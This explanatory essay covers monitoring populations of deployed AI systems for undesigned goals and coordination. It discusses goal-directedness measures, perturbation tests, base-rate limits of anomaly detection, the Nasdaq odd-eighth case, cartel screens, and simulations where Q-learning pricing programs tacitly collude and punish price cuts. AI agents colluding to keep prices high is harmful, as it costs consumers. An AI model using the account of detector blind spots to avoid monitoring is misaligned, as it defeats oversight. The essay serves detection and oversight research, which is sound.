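# Monitoring whole populations of deployed AI systems for goals and coordination that nobody designed

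## What is being looked for, and why rare behaviour is hard to find

Population-level monitoring of AI systems means looking for patterns across many deployed systems, or across many runs of one system, instead of judging each one alone. It uses telemetry, the records that a running system produces about its own activity, such as prices, bids, clicks, messages and actions. Companies mostly keep these records for purposes like billing and debugging, but the records might also contain traces of something nobody intended. For example, a thousand programs could together be keeping a price high, or steering an audience in one direction, even though no engineer wrote that aim into any of them and no single log looks odd.

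Whether aggregate records could reveal optimisation or coordination that no one designed depends partly on statistics and partly on definitions. Definitions matter because an analyst who cannot say what would count as a discovery will find either nothing or whatever she hoped to find. The question arises in practice for four kinds of system.

Recommenders choose which videos, posts or products a person sees next, usually by predicting what that person will click or watch. They learn from users' responses, which their recommendations also shape, so a log of clicks mixes the users' tastes with the recommender's influence on them.

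Advertising auctions sell space on web pages and in search results, often just before the page loads. Many advertisers use software that bids to meet a target within a budget, and the same programs bid against each other repeatedly.

Pricing software sets prices for sellers such as petrol stations and online shops, and adjusts them as costs, demand and rivals' prices change. Some of it follows fixed rules and some learns by trial and error. The worry, as with advertising bids, is algorithmic collusion, in which algorithms keep prices above the competitive level, or bids below it, without anyone having told them to coordinate.

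Fleets of AI agents are the newest of the four. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the long-standing ambition behind them as building artificial agents that autonomously carry out complex or costly tasks for people. Each run of an agent leaves a transcript, the full record of its inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs. Unlike bidding programs, agents built on language models can also write to one another in plain words.

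### What counts as pursuing a goal

People often speak loosely of machines having goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and at more length in *True Believers* (1981), that ascribing goals is a way of predicting behaviour. To take what he called the intentional stance, one treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The alternatives are to predict from the laws of physics, or from the assumption that the thing will work as its makers designed it. Anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything, but the resulting predictions can fail, so evidence can count against the claim that a system has a goal.

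The test can be too easy to pass. Dennett gives the example of a lectern in a lecture room. If we suppose that it wants above all to stay where it is, at the centre of the civilised world, we will correctly predict every time that it stays put. But the intentional stance has added nothing, because everyone already knew it would.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the contest between descriptions into arithmetic. They compared two accounts of the same behaviour. A "device" account is a rule that maps inputs to outputs; an "agent" account is a goal plus a tendency to choose actions that serve it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives

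probability of "agent" = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the candidate goals, and D is their probability averaged over the candidate rules. The team tried this on a marker moving about a small grid, with four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the marker ran in circles, the device account won easily. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent account won by odds of about 940 to 1. A path along the walls looks purposeful to a human eye, yet "turn right when there is a wall in front" explained it better than any goal on the list.

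In one of their trials, the marker headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to another. The device account fitted better when the model kept goals fixed, but the agent account fitted much better once the researchers allowed goals to switch midway. This should worry anyone who plans to do this at scale, because the result depended on which possibilities the analysts had thought to include.

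A later measure grades goal-directedness instead of choosing between two labels. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call it maximum entropy goal-directedness. Their simplest case is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end, that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To score it, imagine a family of model mice that seek cheese with every possible degree of skill and are otherwise as random as they can be. Pick the model that best predicts the real mouse, which here is one that also goes the right way 80% of the time. Then take the average logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract what a coin toss would have achieved:

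(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, while a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A system also scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect, so the lectern scores zero. Even perfect play scores low on an easy goal, because many other ways of behaving would also have reached it. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure captures how unlikely the pattern is to have arisen by accident, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

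The method extends to cases where nobody knows the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to influence its users' preferences, without a clear idea in what way. The analyst then searches a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The result still depends on which outcomes she measures, so a system that steers hard towards something she left out can get a misleadingly low score. More importantly for monitoring deployed systems, she cannot compute the measure from observational data alone. She has to run other policies in the same environment to see what they would have achieved, and telemetry records only what the deployed systems did.

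### Why a disturbance tells more than a record

A thermostat and a stopped clock can both produce a flat line in a log, with the room at 20°C every hour and the clock at ten past four. Watching for another month won't reveal that only the thermostat corrects for changes, but disturbing them will. Opening a window makes the temperature dip, then the boiler burns harder and brings the room back to 20°C, whereas the clock's hands stay at six if someone moves them there.

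*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. Kenton and colleagues criticise the approach in *Agents and Devices* because it considers only what a system actually does, and so might classify the rock as an agent.

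Under this definition, the thermostat is not an agent by itself, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would go on switching it at the wrong times. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. The same applies to most software that learns in training and then runs with its learning switched off, since only the training process adapts. Anyone who finds a recommender system steering towards some outcome therefore has to work out whether the steering comes from the program, its regular retraining, or the staff who decide which version to keep.

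For whole populations, a looser definition is sometimes more useful. Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, despite perturbations. This definition doesn't require a separate engine or mind that does the optimising. A market could meet it by returning to the same high price after every shock, even if no single program in the market steers towards that price. The definition of goal-directed behaviour that matters for monitoring draws on all of these accounts. Behaviour is goal-directed if it is best predicted by assuming that a system steers towards an outcome and returns to it after a disturbance.

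The claim that a system is controlling something is attractive mainly because it can be refuted. Perceptual control theory, a theory of how organisms keep what they perceive near a desired state, has a procedure called the Test for checking such a claim from outside the system. *Tutorial PCT* maintains that the Test will show when there is no control.

Passive records can also mislead by hiding effective control. On cold nights a thermostat makes the boiler burn more fuel to keep the room at 20°C, so a log of fuel use and room temperature shows almost no correlation. An analyst who looks for programs whose actions correlate with an outcome is therefore least likely to notice the ones that control it best. She has to look at the programs' effort as well as the result, and at moments when something outside the system disturbed it. Some telemetry happens to include such moments, such as a server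 outage, a new tax or a competitor closing down.

Researchers can create the disturbances themselves when they study AI agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes to a goal square. They mirrored and rotated the mazes and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to quirks of the layout. They then added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. A monitor that saw only those moves might have mistaken collecting keys for the model's goal.

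Arghal and colleagues say that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. A system may fail because it lacks the skill rather than the goal, and a system with a bad goal may behave well while that serves it. They would also examine the model's internal activity. Other results suggest similar limits. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) inferred simulated agents' motivations almost perfectly from observation, but their belief systems less than half the time. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived theoretical bounds on how far behavioural data alone can predict an agent's actions in an unfamiliar environment.

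*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a sharper objection, denying that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. The formal measures require the goal to be specified first, including whether it is to win a match or to win it by a margin. They also assume a single agent in an environment whose other parts do not respond to it. If two mice in a maze are watching each other, each has to guess what the other will guess, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Populations of AI systems also contain agents that respond to one another, so the formal measures are of little direct use for monitoring them. Disturbing a system and observing its response is still useful, because it does not require working out all those guesses.

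### Three explanations for one pattern

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road use pricing software, and both raise their prices on the same morning every week. They may share a cause, such as a wholesaler who changes prices on Mondays. The cause may instead be a human instruction, if the owners agreed by phone or told their software to match the station opposite. Or the two programs may have adjusted to each other, without any agreement, until neither station gained by changing its price first. Economists call this tacit coordination.

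A common cause, coordination and a human instruction can all produce identical price records. A common cause should show up in the inputs, and the pattern should weaken once the analyst allows for wholesale costs. The pattern should also persist if the two stations can no longer see each other's prices, whereas one produced by coordination should not. A human instruction leaves traces outside the price data, in emails, contracts, settings and prompts.

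A shared cause of similar behaviour is especially easy to overlook in fleets of agents. A thousand copies of one model have the same training, so they may all choose the same odd file name or shortcut without any contact between them, and to an outsider they look coordinated.

It is not always clear whether a human instructed a behaviour. An owner who tells pricing software to maximise profit has given an instruction, but not an instruction to coordinate. If high prices follow, the coordination is the programs' own if the software learned that undercutting provokes retaliation, but not if a vendor tuned the product to avoid price wars. A pattern should be called "unexplained" only after someone has ruled out both a common cause and a human instruction, which nobody has done for most patterns in most data.

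### What anomaly detection misses

Anomaly detection is the obvious tool for finding something that nobody can describe in advance. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) defines it as treating everything unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. Early versions learned what normal behaviour was and raised an alarm at departures from it. The alternative, signature detection, works from a list of known bad patterns. It misses anything new, and no such list exists for coordination that nobody designed.

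Anomaly detection can learn to treat the behaviour it should catch as normal. Axelsson notes that an attacker can gradually train such a system to accept illegitimate activity. This can also happen without an attacker. If pricing programs had settled on high prices before the records began, the detector would have learned that high prices were normal. It would raise no alarm for years, then raise one when the coordination broke down and prices fell.

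The remedy is to compare the system with something other than its own past, such as a similar market without the software, an estimate of the competitive price, or a simulation in which the programs cannot observe one another. Each comparison depends on assumptions, and much of the argument in real cases is about them.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

Even a good test for the right thing can be nearly useless if the thing is rare. Four quantities decide the matter. The base rate is how common the thing is in the population. Recall is the share of true cases that the test catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true, is what an investigator cares about, and Bayes' rule derives it from the other three:

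precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

AI companies have begun to publish figures from searches of their agents' transcripts, but an invented example shows more clearly why rare behaviour is hard to find. In this example, 10 million runs include 10 true cases, and the test has 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
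|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Innocent runs | 9,999,990 | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

The test flags about 10,000 runs, and about one in a thousand of those flags is correct. One person would need about 40 working weeks to read all the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each. Perfect recall would add only a tenth of a true case. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

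Axelsson's paper is the classic statement of this problem for computer security. He imagined a small installation producing a million log entries a day, including two intrusions that touch ten entries each. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% are still real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. The anomaly detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-alarm rates several orders of magnitude higher than he thought a useful detector could have.

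He also worried that operators would stop trusting the alarms. Studies in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people do so well before half of the warnings are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless.

If a second test on the flagged runs were as good as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 10 and keep nearly all the true cases. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because an innocent oddity that sets off the first test will often set off the second.

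The choice of what to count matters more. Axelsson raised this problem as the "unit of analysis" and left it open. Coordination is a property of groups, and 10 million runs make about 50 trillion possible pairs. The same test, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would flag about 50 billion of them. Testing larger units produces far fewer false alarms. If an analyst tests 1,000 whole markets and 10 of them are coordinated, a test with the same recall and false-positive rate flags about 11, including the 10 coordinated ones. Economists call such a test a screen when they run it on market data to pick out cases worth investigating. However, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is much harder to reach for a market than for a single run, because honest competitors react to the same news and can look coordinated, as the bidders in Ethereum's block auctions do.

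## Nasdaq dealers in 1994: price records that exposed human coordination

In 1994 two finance professors found signs in Nasdaq price records that dealers were coordinating. Because the dealers were people, investigators could later question them under oath and listen to recordings of their phone calls.

Each Nasdaq dealer, or market maker, quoted a bid, the price at which they would buy a share, and a higher ask, the price at which they would sell it. The average share had about eleven dealers, and the busiest had as many as 60. If one dealer quoted $20.00 and $20.75 and another quoted $20.50 and $21.25, an investor could sell at $20.50 and buy at $20.75. This gap between the best bid and the best ask, called the inside spread, was a cost to small investors and a large part of what dealers earned. Dealers quoted shares priced above $10 in eighths of a dollar, so competition could in principle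 narrow the gap to 12.5 cents.

### The missing odd eighths

*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares. In 70 of them, including Apple and Lotus, dealers almost never quoted in odd eighths (prices ending in 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 or 87.5 cents). Even eighths are quarters, so the inside spread in those shares was almost never below 25 cents.

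The professors compared the 1991 quotes with those for 100 shares of similar price and company size on the New York and American stock exchanges (Eisenbeiss 2002, *Competition, Market Structure, and Market Imperfections*). Odd eighths made up more than 40% of quotes on the two exchanges and less than 16% on Nasdaq. The odd-eighth quotes that did appear in the 70 shares lasted less than two minutes on average, while even-eighth quotes lasted 20 to 35 minutes.

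Christie and Schultz tested innocent explanations, but found that the negotiation hypothesis, trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads could not explain the missing quotes. The negotiation hypothesis is that traders prefer round numbers because a coarser scale makes negotiation quicker, and even eighths were somewhat more common on the other exchanges too. Dealers may also want a wider spread on volatile or thinly traded shares, because those are riskier to hold.

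The researchers said they could offer no plausible explanation other than collusion, but they did not claim to have proved it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (26 May 1994). An executive of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry body that ran and policed Nasdaq, called the study irresponsible and slanderous.

Nobody had published such a detailed analysis of the prices before, but people in the industry already knew about the practice. According to notes of a 1990 NASD committee meeting, one member said that big firms telephoned dealers who narrowed spreads. In August 1993, *Forbes* quoted a veteran trader who had received such calls. The price data showed how widespread the practice was.

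### The quotes come back

On 27 May 1994, the day after the first press reports, dealers in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. The same happened with Apple on the next trading day. In *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) examined individual dealers' quotes for Apple and Microsoft and found that virtually all of the dealers had changed their quotes at the same time.

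Dealers may have narrowed their spreads for reasons other than the publicity, so the change was not necessarily an admission of coordination. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found that about a hundred traders had met at the offices of the investment bank Bear Stearns on 24 May. NASD officers there urged them to narrow spreads, warning that companies might otherwise leave for the New York Stock Exchange. The officers' slides listed several of the shares whose spreads fell that week. Traders at the firm that first narrowed its spread on Microsoft gave another reason, a recent stock split.

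The dealers also moved together partly because of a Nasdaq rule that limited each dealer's spread to 125% of the average of the three narrowest. Once three dealers in a share had cut their spreads from 75 cents to 50, the others had to cut theirs to 62.5 cents or less. In at least one case, a trader narrowed the spread in Cisco to get back at a rival who had done so in Microsoft.

The change lasted, which makes it harder to attribute to a single meeting or a stock split. The Justice Department followed 224 of the most heavily traded stocks. Before the publicity, dealers avoided odd eighths at least 99% of the time in nearly 70% of those stocks. By March 1996 they did so in about 15%, and the average inside spread had fallen from 44 cents to 32 cents.

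### What the tapes added

The Justice Department opened an inquiry in the summer of 1994, and the SEC opened its own that autumn. Both had more detailed data than the professors, which let them work out the rule that dealers were following. A dealer whose own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart quoted only in even eighths. To use an odd eighth, a dealer first had to narrow that gap, which raised the risk of having to trade at a bad moment. The SEC analysed more than 18 million quote changes and found a sharp line between the two groups of shares.

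The most telling price evidence came from Instinet, an electronic system where dealers traded the same shares and could post prices anonymously. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) compared the two systems for ten of the largest shares in which odd eighths were rare on Nasdaq. On Instinet, the same firms used odd eighths 40% to 50% of the time. The avoidance of odd eighths on Nasdaq therefore cannot have come from the shares or from the traders' mental habits. However, the systems differed in more than anonymity. Dealers did not think they had to match Instinet prices for their retail customers, so offering a better price there cost them less.

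The department called the parallel pricing "some--but not conclusive--evidence" of an illegal agreement. Its other evidence included more than 225 depositions and about 4,500 hours of telephone recordings that some firms had routinely made. Traders testified that senior colleagues had taught them the convention and that breaking it was "unprofessional". On one tape, a trader complains that someone at another firm is "trading it in eighths and he's embarrassing your firm". Other dealers refused to trade with those who kept breaking the convention.

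No witness could say how or exactly when the convention began, and the department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers. Traders said it went back at least three decades, which would make it older than Nasdaq. The coordination may therefore have had no designer, although many people knowingly enforced it. Investigators could tell from price data that dealers followed a rule, but they needed the tapes and testimony to establish that dealers punished those who broke it.

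Twenty-four firms settled with the Justice Department in July 1996 without admitting anything. They agreed to record and listen to a random sample of their traders' calls. Parallel conduct alone could not establish a breach of the settlement. The department explained in *Justice Department Charges 24 Major Nasdaq Securities Firms with Fixing Transaction Costs* (1996) that the law gave it no power to seek damages or fines in such a case. The SEC censured the NASD for failing to act on what it knew, and the NASD committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and enforcement. Investors sued separately, and 37 brokerages settled for $1.03 billion in 1998.

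### The case against collusion

Many economists thought collusion implausible. The Financial Economists Roundtable's *Statement on The Structure of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (1995) argued that lasting collusion generally requires few firms and high barriers to entry, whereas Nasdaq had dozens of dealers in its busiest shares and almost any securities firm could join them. The Roundtable's members accepted that Nasdaq spreads were substantially wider than those on the New York exchange and that ordinary economic factors did not explain the difference, but they blamed the market's structure rather than collusion. Cornerstone Research's *Nasdaq market makers antitrust litigation* recounts that economists working for the defendants concluded that collusion was "extraordinarily unlikely" to explain the pattern.

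One structural explanation was order preferencing, in which a broker sends its customers' orders to a favoured dealer, who only has to match the best price on the screen. Dealers then have little reason to offer a better price, because doing so attracts little extra business. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, argued that preferencing could account for the missing quotes without collusion. Kandel and Marx (1997) took a middle position in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, showing that when prices can move only in fixed steps, competition need not push spreads down to dealers' costs, and that avoiding odd steps can help dealers coordinate.

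Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied shares that had moved from Nasdaq to other exchanges. If their spreads had been wide because the shares were costly to deal in, they should have stayed wide after the move. Instead, spreads fell at once in the shares whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, but not in the others. The result also weighs against the structural explanation, because both groups of shares had left the same market. Barclay was a consultant to the investors who were suing.

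The Roundtable wrote ten months before the Justice Department published its evidence from the tapes, which largely rebuts the argument that there were too many dealers to collude. Sixty dealers could sustain the convention because every quote appeared on everyone's screen and each dealer needed the others to trade with. Newcomers could enter easily, but they depended on the other dealers too. The structural economists were right that the pattern of quotes did not by itself prove collusion, but they were too confident in ruling it out.

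### Screens for cartels

Competition agencies have since routinely used statistical screens. A simple one looks for unusually stable prices. Cartel members tend to change prices rarely, because each change needs a new understanding among them and may look like cheating, so they pass on fewer of the changes in their costs. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, Abrantes-Metz, Froeb, Geweke and Taylor (2006) studied a conspiracy to rig bids for supplying frozen fish to the American military. When the conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation, a measure of how much prices vary, rose by more than 200%. They then searched petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, for pockets of similarly stable prices and found none.

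Other screens test for structural breaks, which are abrupt changes in the level or behaviour of prices that changes in costs or demand don't explain. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, found 67 shares whose dealers started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped, often within a single day. Breaks like these are easy to see, but a market-wide search would not have found when the Nasdaq convention began, because it was older than the records.

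Machine-learning screens combine several such clues. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels*, studied Swiss construction contracts. In a rigged tender, the firms agree who will win, and the others submit higher bids for show. These sham bids are often close together and noticeably above the winning bid. Huber and Imhof summarised the spread and shape of the distribution of bids in each tender, then trained models on part of the data and tested them on the rest. The models classified more than 80% of the tenders correctly, though accuracy differed between rigged and competitive ones.

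When rigged tenders are rare, an error rate of nearly one in five means that most flags are false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 tenders are rigged and a screen classifies 80% of each kind correctly, it flags 80 rigged tenders and 1,980 competitive ones, so about one flag in 26 is correct.

The published accuracy may also be too high, because the examples come from cartels that someone reported or that left enough evidence for a conviction, and more careful cartels may bid differently. The "competitive" examples may include collusion that nobody has found. If tenders from one cartel are in both the training data and the test data, the test shows only that a model can recognise more of that cartel's tenders.

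Huber, Imhof and Ishii (2022), in *Transnational Machine Learning with Screens for Flagging Bid-Rigging Cartels*, classified 88% to 97% of tenders correctly when they trained and tested models on Japanese data. Accuracy fell substantially when they trained on Japanese data and tested on Swiss data, or the reverse, because some competitive Japanese tenders resembled rigged Swiss ones.

### A test that needs no known cartels

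The strongest recent method uses no training examples. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2022) noticed that winning bids for Japanese public contracts tended to have surprisingly few losing bids just above them. A competitive firm should not leave such a gap, because it could have charged more and still won.

Suppose a firm with cost c bids b, and wins with probability P. Its expected profit is (b − c) × P. If it would win just as often after raising every bid by 1%, it is giving money away, whatever its costs. If a higher bid would sometimes lose, so that the probability falls to Q, the original bid makes sense only if

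(b − c) × P ≥ (1.01b − c) × Q

For example, if the firm wins 25% of the time and would still win 24% after the increase, its profit margin must be at least 24% of its bid, because with a smaller margin it would have done better to bid higher. An analyst can then ask whether such a margin is plausible in that trade.

Chassang and colleagues designed their tests so that, given enough auctions, competitive firms pass whatever their costs and whatever they know about their rivals. This protects honest firms whose bids move together for ordinary reasons, which screens for correlated bids can wrongly flag. But the tests also catch fewer cartels, because a cartel can pass by placing some of its sham bids just above the winner's. Failing the test does not prove an agreement, since a firm may just bid badly.

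The method works because firms commit to sealed bids before seeing their rivals' prices, so the record shows what would have happened if one firm had bid 1% more. Ordinary price records do not show this, because rivals can see a price change and respond to it.

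## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high in simulation

In a simulation, researchers can change one seller's price and record how its rival responds. They also know what instructions the pricing software was given and what price would result from competition. Outsiders rarely know any of this about petrol stations, Amazon sellers or rented homes, so simulations give the clearest evidence that software can coordinate without being designed to. It is harder to say how far these results apply to real markets, which are more complex.

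Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran the best-known experiment (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). Their two pricing programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, even though they could not communicate and were not told to cooperate.

### How Q-learning works

The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table of scores, with a row for each state, or situation the program can be in, and a column for each action it can take. In this experiment, the state was the pair of prices the two firms had charged in the previous period, and the action was the price to charge next. Each score estimates the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that state, with later profit counting less than immediate profit.

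In each period the program looks up the row for the current state and usually picks the price with the highest score. It then receives a reward, which is its profit for the period, and observes the new state. Finally it adjusts the one cell it has just used:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new state)

The learning rate, α, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor, δ, sets how much future profits count. At 0.95, a profit one period away is worth 95% of the same profit now. Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the program earns 0.34, and the best score in the new state is 5.20. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the new score is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 5.20) = 5.04.

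The program sometimes picks a price at random, which is called exploration, because if it always picked the price with the highest score, it might never discover that another price was better. Calvano and colleagues made every choice random at the start and then gradually reduced the share of random choices. At the settings they studied most closely, about two thirds of choices were still random after 100,000 periods, and about 2% after a million.

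In a stable environment and with enough exploration, Q-learning eventually finds the best policy. A rival that is also learning makes the environment unstable, so two competing programs are not guaranteed to settle on fixed strategies or to find good ones. The researchers had to check afterwards whether the programs had done either.

### Two firms and fifteen prices

Each firm sells a product that costs 1 to make. Customers choose between the two products and buying nothing, according to a standard formula called logit demand:

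share of firm 1 = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, 2 is the quality of each product, and 0.25 reflects how different the products seem to customers. The 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing.

The competitive price is the one at which neither firm would gain by changing its own price alone. With this formula, that happens when the markup over cost equals 0.25 divided by the share of customers who do not buy from the firm. The monopoly price is the one that gives the two firms the largest combined profit, and there the markup equals 0.25 divided by the share of customers who buy nothing. Solving the two conditions gives these values:

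| | Price | Each firm's share of customers | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.473 | 47% | 0.223 |
| Monopoly | 1.925 | 36% | 0.337 |

Both firms are better off at 1.925, but each has an incentive to undercut the other. If one cuts its price to about 1.66 while the other keeps charging 1.925, its profit rises to 0.41 and its rival's falls to 0.20.

The programs chose from fifteen evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. Their memory covered only the last period, so each program's table had 225 states and 3,375 cells.

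To measure the outcome, the researchers used what later papers call the Collusion Index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. An average profit of 0.32 per firm, for example, gives an index of about 0.85. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination, and 0.85 at the settings they studied most closely. In 28% of those sessions both firms ended up charging one constant price, and in the rest they charged different prices or moved through a repeating cycle.

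### What happens after a forced price cut

Many economists, including Calvano and colleagues, count high prices as collusion only if rewards and punishments sustain them. In this market, a firm that undercuts the monopoly price gains about 0.07 in profit once. If its rival then charges the competitive price forever, the firm that undercut loses about 0.11 in every later period. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable for a firm whose discount factor is above roughly 0.4.

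The programs' behavior was mostly consistent with this reasoning. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. That is close to the competitive level, since rounding the competitive price up to the nearest permitted price would alone give an index of about 0.12.

A forced price cut tests for punishment more directly. Once the programs have finished learning, the researchers force one to cut its price, then let both follow their tables again. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs punished the cut for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices.

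Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, forced price cuts on trained programs and, as a control, on programs that had made only a single update. When the trained programs set their prices simultaneously, their reactions formed a distinct group, with a punishment followed by a return to high prices. The control programs showed no clear pattern.

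Calvano and colleagues also checked whether the programs could have earned more with different strategies. In about half of the sessions at the main settings, neither program could have done better given the other's strategy. Across all sessions, the programs earned on average only 0.2% less than they could have. The strategies were rarely optimal in every state, though, which isn't surprising when a program has encountered many of those states only a few times.

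### Too slow, too carefully tuned, or badly trained

The most obvious objection is that learning takes far too long. At mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changed them every minute would need about 19 months. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue, but note that prices start to rise much earlier.

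A firm could train its program in a simulation before using it, but the program would then meet an unfamiliar rival. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) trained pairs of programs and then matched them with programs from other pairs. The average index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. Q-learning programs seem to learn to cooperate with one particular partner, which makes the objection about speed harder to answer.

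Another objection is that the programs reach strongly collusive prices only with settings that their designers would have to choose jointly. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of settings as a game between the designers. Each designer could choose from 1,000 combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor, and the team simulated all one million pairings. They found exactly one pairing in which neither designer would gain by changing only their own settings, and its prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. The team therefore regards strongly collusive prices as explicit collusion between people.

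Calvano and colleagues' index was high across 10,000 combinations, so their result did not depend on one particular setting. But both firms had the same settings in each combination, and the researchers counted only profits earned after learning had finished. Carissimo and colleagues also counted profits earned during learning, over a much shorter run of 40,000 rounds, in a market where the cheaper firm wins every customer. The two results are compatible. Competing designers who tune their programs separately may well avoid collusion, but this argument is less reassuring when one vendor or platform supplies the software to all of them.

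The most fundamental objection is that high prices may come from poor learning rather than strategy. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises the main criticisms. Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) showed that seemingly collusive outcomes can arise when programs explore too little. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) found that prices depend on whether a program learns only from the price it charged or also from what other prices would have earned.

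Conjeaud and colleagues explain how this can happen with two programs that have no memory and therefore cannot punish each other. Each program can charge a high or a low price, and keeps a score for each price based on what it earns. While both charge the high price, both earn well and the score for that price rises. Then one tries the low price by chance and earns more, and soon both are charging it. Both then earn less, so the score for the low price falls. The score for the high price stays where it was, because the programs update only the score for the price they use. Eventually the high price has the better score again, and both return to it at about the same time.

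In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to Asker and co-authors that the outcome depends on how programs explore, and that programs which explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. Their tests with forced price cuts support this, since a program without memory could not respond to a cut. However, Conjeaud and colleagues cite a finding by Epivent and Lambin (2024) that such programs punish price rises as well as price cuts, even after settling below the competitive price. Testers should therefore force price rises too, because a program that responds to any disturbance with low prices may be returning to its usual pattern in a roundabout way rather than deterring undercutting.

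One of Calvano and colleagues' own results also partly supports the critics. When they lowered the discount factor below 0.35, the index rose slightly again, even though future punishment should have mattered even less. They attribute this to a side effect on the speed of learning. The evidence for punishment in their main experiment is good, but an index of 0.85 probably includes some profit unrelated to punishment.

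### When sellers change prices at different times

In most of these experiments, both programs set their prices at the same time, which real shops rarely do. Conjeaud and colleagues let each program change its price at random times and varied how often both changed at once.

Programs without memory hardly colluded when they changed prices independently. If one switched to the high price, the other was still charging the low one, so they could not move back up together. Programs that could see only a rival's average price since their own last change also needed frequent simultaneous changes to collude. But programs that could see the rival's current price still colluded and punished price cuts even when they never changed prices together.

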